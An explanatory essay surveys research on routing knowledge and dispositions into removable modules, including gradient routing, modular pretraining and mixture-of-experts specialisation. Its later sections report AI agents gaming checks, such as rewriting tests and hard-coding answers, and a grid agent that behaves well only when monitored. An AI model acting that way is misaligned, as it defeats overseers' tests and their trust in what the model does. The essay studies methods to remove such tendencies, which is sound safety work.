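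Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge escapes from the reserved part. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so that it could update the whole network. In one run, this unlabelled Spanish came to 144 million tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

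965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. It was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

Shilov and colleagues also isolated biology in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. This reduced the model's general knowledge by about as much as training with 5% less compute would have. When they retrained the model on biology, it took 350 steps to catch up with an ordinary model, as did a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model put through a conventional method for unlearning biology took 50 steps. This suggests that deleting the reserved weights had removed the knowledge, whereas the conventional method had mostly hidden it.

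### Isolating several topics in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), work done at AE Studio with Anthropic, presents a version for several topics. Each feed-forward block has a large core and a small module for each topic. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the core works with or without it.

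Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module was nearly as effective as never training on its topic. A single training run could replace five models trained on separately filtered data, and this held in models with up to 5 billion weights.

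They report results as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary training run that an ordinary model needs to predict the same text equally well. The table gives the ratios for a small model trained on children's stories. Four story topics, including alien encounters, were removable. The last column shows how much an adversary could recover by briefly retraining the model on the removed topics.

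| Training method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, core never learns from the topics | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Modules, core learns from 30% of topic batches | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Modules, core learns from all topic batches | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
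| Ordinary training, then unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Separate expert for each topic, no shared core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The ratio of 0.77 for removed topics is close to the 0.78 reached by models that never trained on those topics. Both ratios are high because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires general English, which no method should remove.

The first three rows are good evidence about uniformity because they use the same stories and architecture and differ only in how often the core learns from the special topics. The ratio for removed topics fell from 0.89 when the core always learned from them to 0.69 when it never did, so the update rule caused much of the mixing. But isolation also hurt performance on the topics the model was supposed to keep, where the ratio fell from 1.04 to 0.88, and on general stories, where it fell from 0.97 to 0.90, because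 the core could no longer use what it would have learned from the special topics. In the last row, which is the extreme case, each expert had to learn basic English by itself, and those for rare topics had little text to learn it from.

The case for isolation is stronger when labels are missing. When half of the training data had no label, a model with modules had a ratio of 0.60 on the removed topics, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower (0.96 compared with 0.99). Filtering does worse on the removed topics because the unlabelled virology papers stay in the training data and the whole network learns from them.

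With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well. It trains a model on general text, freezes it and then trains a small adapter for each topic. Masking during pretraining may therefore be unnecessary as long as training on each topic changes only that topic's weights. With either method, the training that turns a language model into an assistant might undo the separation. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning as an open problem, and Anthropic hasn't applied their method to its production models.

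### Experts that specialise without labels

Roland and colleagues had to name their topics in advance. Mixture-of-experts models divide up the work without named topics. They replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a score for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

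output = Σ p_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and p_i is the router's weight for it. Many models also have a shared expert that is always active. Training usually includes a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, since otherwise a few could end up doing all the work.

In standard models of this kind, experts tend to specialise in types of word, such as prepositions or punctuation, rather than in subjects such as mathematics or law. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed this by having the router first pick a pool of experts for each document and requiring every token in the document to use experts from that pool. A document usually has one topic, so experts that are used together come to specialise in the same topics.

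The researchers compared two models with the same architecture and the same trillion tokens of training data. Each had 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, with 8 active for any token. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history. With a quarter of the experts left, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. With an eighth left, the standard model lost about 15 points and EMO about 3.

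With all its experts in place, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard model on four of five sets of tests, and slightly above it on the fifth. That is a small loss for a large change in organisation. But the test of the chosen experts shows only that they are sufficient for a subject. To show that physics is localized in the physics experts, Wang and colleagues would also have to remove those experts and check that the model loses physics but keeps history.

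Competition can have a similar effect in image networks. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided layers of 512 neurons into groups and let only the most active group pass on its output. They added one penalty for spreading an image over several groups and another for using some groups much more than others. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, used the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. In earlier work, a penalty that clustered the weights had separated the wiring but hadn't reliably produced specialised groups, so separate wiring alone may not be enough to localise a function.

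Developers can also choose the division themselves. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi et al., ICLR 2026) divided the layers of pretrained language models into four experts based on human brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Removing an expert substantially lowered scores in its domain. Moral judgement would presumably fall mostly under social reasoning, but honesty about a car's service record would involve at least two of the four experts.

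In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation correctly in code, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, sparser models were less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

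### From topics to values

Virology is a convenient topic to isolate because it has its own literature. Roland and colleagues could take virology papers from a biomedical archive, and most users would not need the knowledge that was removed. Honesty has no such literature, because truth and lies appear together in texts on every subject. If developers routed every passage about lying to a removable module, they would mostly isolate the concept of lying rather than the disposition to lie.

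EMO's constraint has the same limitation. It groups experts by what stays the same within a document, which is usually the topic. It might separate honesty if documents were consistently honest or dishonest, but most aren't.

A disposition that applies everywhere would have to be active everywhere, which makes it harder to keep separate. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, when training always switched on one of the topic modules during general text, the core came to depend on having a module active. Its compute ratio without any modules fell to 0.79, from about 0.93 at moderate settings. An honesty module that was active in every conversation could likewise become necessary for ordinary conversation, and the developer then couldn't change it without damaging the rest of the model.

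Dishonesty may be easier to isolate because developers want to delete it, it should be less common than honesty in an assistant's replies, and a monitor can flag some examples. Cloud and colleagues tried an early version of this idea with two goals in a small simulated world. An agent on a grid of 25 squares could go to a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or to a ghost, which they didn't. The researchers could see which one it reached in only some episodes. In those episodes, they limited the update to either an expert reserved for diamonds or one reserved for ghosts. They could then steer the agent to diamonds by using only the diamond expert, even on squares they hadn't monitored. An agent trained with ordinary penalties learned to avoid ghosts when it was monitored and to visit them when it wasn't.

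Separating functions is harder in language models because they already have many concepts before anyone trains them to behave well. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers doubted that fine-tuning could achieve their more ambitious aims once a model had formed its representations of concepts. Later results are more encouraging.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated a tendency to cheat. They froze Qwen3-8B and added two sets of new neurons, one permanent and one removable. They trained the model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve or cheat on, for example by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor flagged one form of cheating. Flagged attempts updated only the removable neurons, and all other attempts updated both sets.

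With both sets active, the model used the flagged form of cheating on up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable set, it cheated in any form on 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before this training. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before. In a control run, every attempt updated both sets of neurons, and the model still cheated on roughly 22% of attempts after the same deletion. This is the clearest evidence that uniform updates can spread a disposition that a different rule would have confined.

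The removable neurons had learned more than one way to cheat. Ward and colleagues tested the model on a different set of programming problems, where it cheated on about 40% of attempts with those neurons and 10% without them. The original model's rate was 11.5%. In many of the cheating attempts, the model wrote the expected answers directly into the program, a method the puzzles hadn't allowed. But when the researchers changed the format of the instructions more, the neurons made almost no difference to cheating in four of five versions. Deleting them in those versions lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The neurons therefore contained some useful skills, as well as a tendency to cheat that still depended on a familiar format.

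A larger experiment gave a stronger but less certain result. Qwen3-32B learned from examples of programming work. Half of the examples involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. The researchers told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. After routing and deletion, it never cheated. A model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and one trained without routing cheated on about 80%. The original weights were frozen, so the permanent neurons must have learned to counteract a tendency the model already had. It isn't clear why honest examples alone didn't have this effect. Ward and colleagues ran each method only once, and most methods did about equally well when nobody told the model to cheat.

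Absorption may explain these results, but the evidence for it is weak. In the arithmetic puzzles, unflagged forms of cheating may have stayed rare because the flagged form already earned the reward, so other forms would have added little reward. When the researchers checked whether cheating mainly updated the removable neurons in smaller models, they didn't find the clear separation that Shilov and colleagues had found for Spanish.

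*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) first trains an adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then freezes it and leaves it attached while the model learns a task. This reduces the training pressure to learn the trait elsewhere in the model. Developers remove the adapter before release. Across nine experiments, this method gave a better balance between suppressing traits and keeping skills than several alternatives, although the size of the advantage is uncertain.

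Nobody seems to have confined honesty, or any other broad value, in this way. Cheating on a test is easier to define than misleading a customer, and a program can detect many cases of cheating. A seller can mislead a customer using only true statements, for example by not mentioning an accident. If a monitor missed lies like this, they would train the permanent part of the model. Honest replies also depend on knowledge of the subject. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a wanted ability from an unwanted one when the two overlap this much.

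The developer could still try the method on the sales assistant by routing flagged lies about cars to removable neurons and then deleting those neurons. As with any claim to have localized a value, the test is whether the assistant then also lies less about medicines and can still write a convincing fictional swindler.
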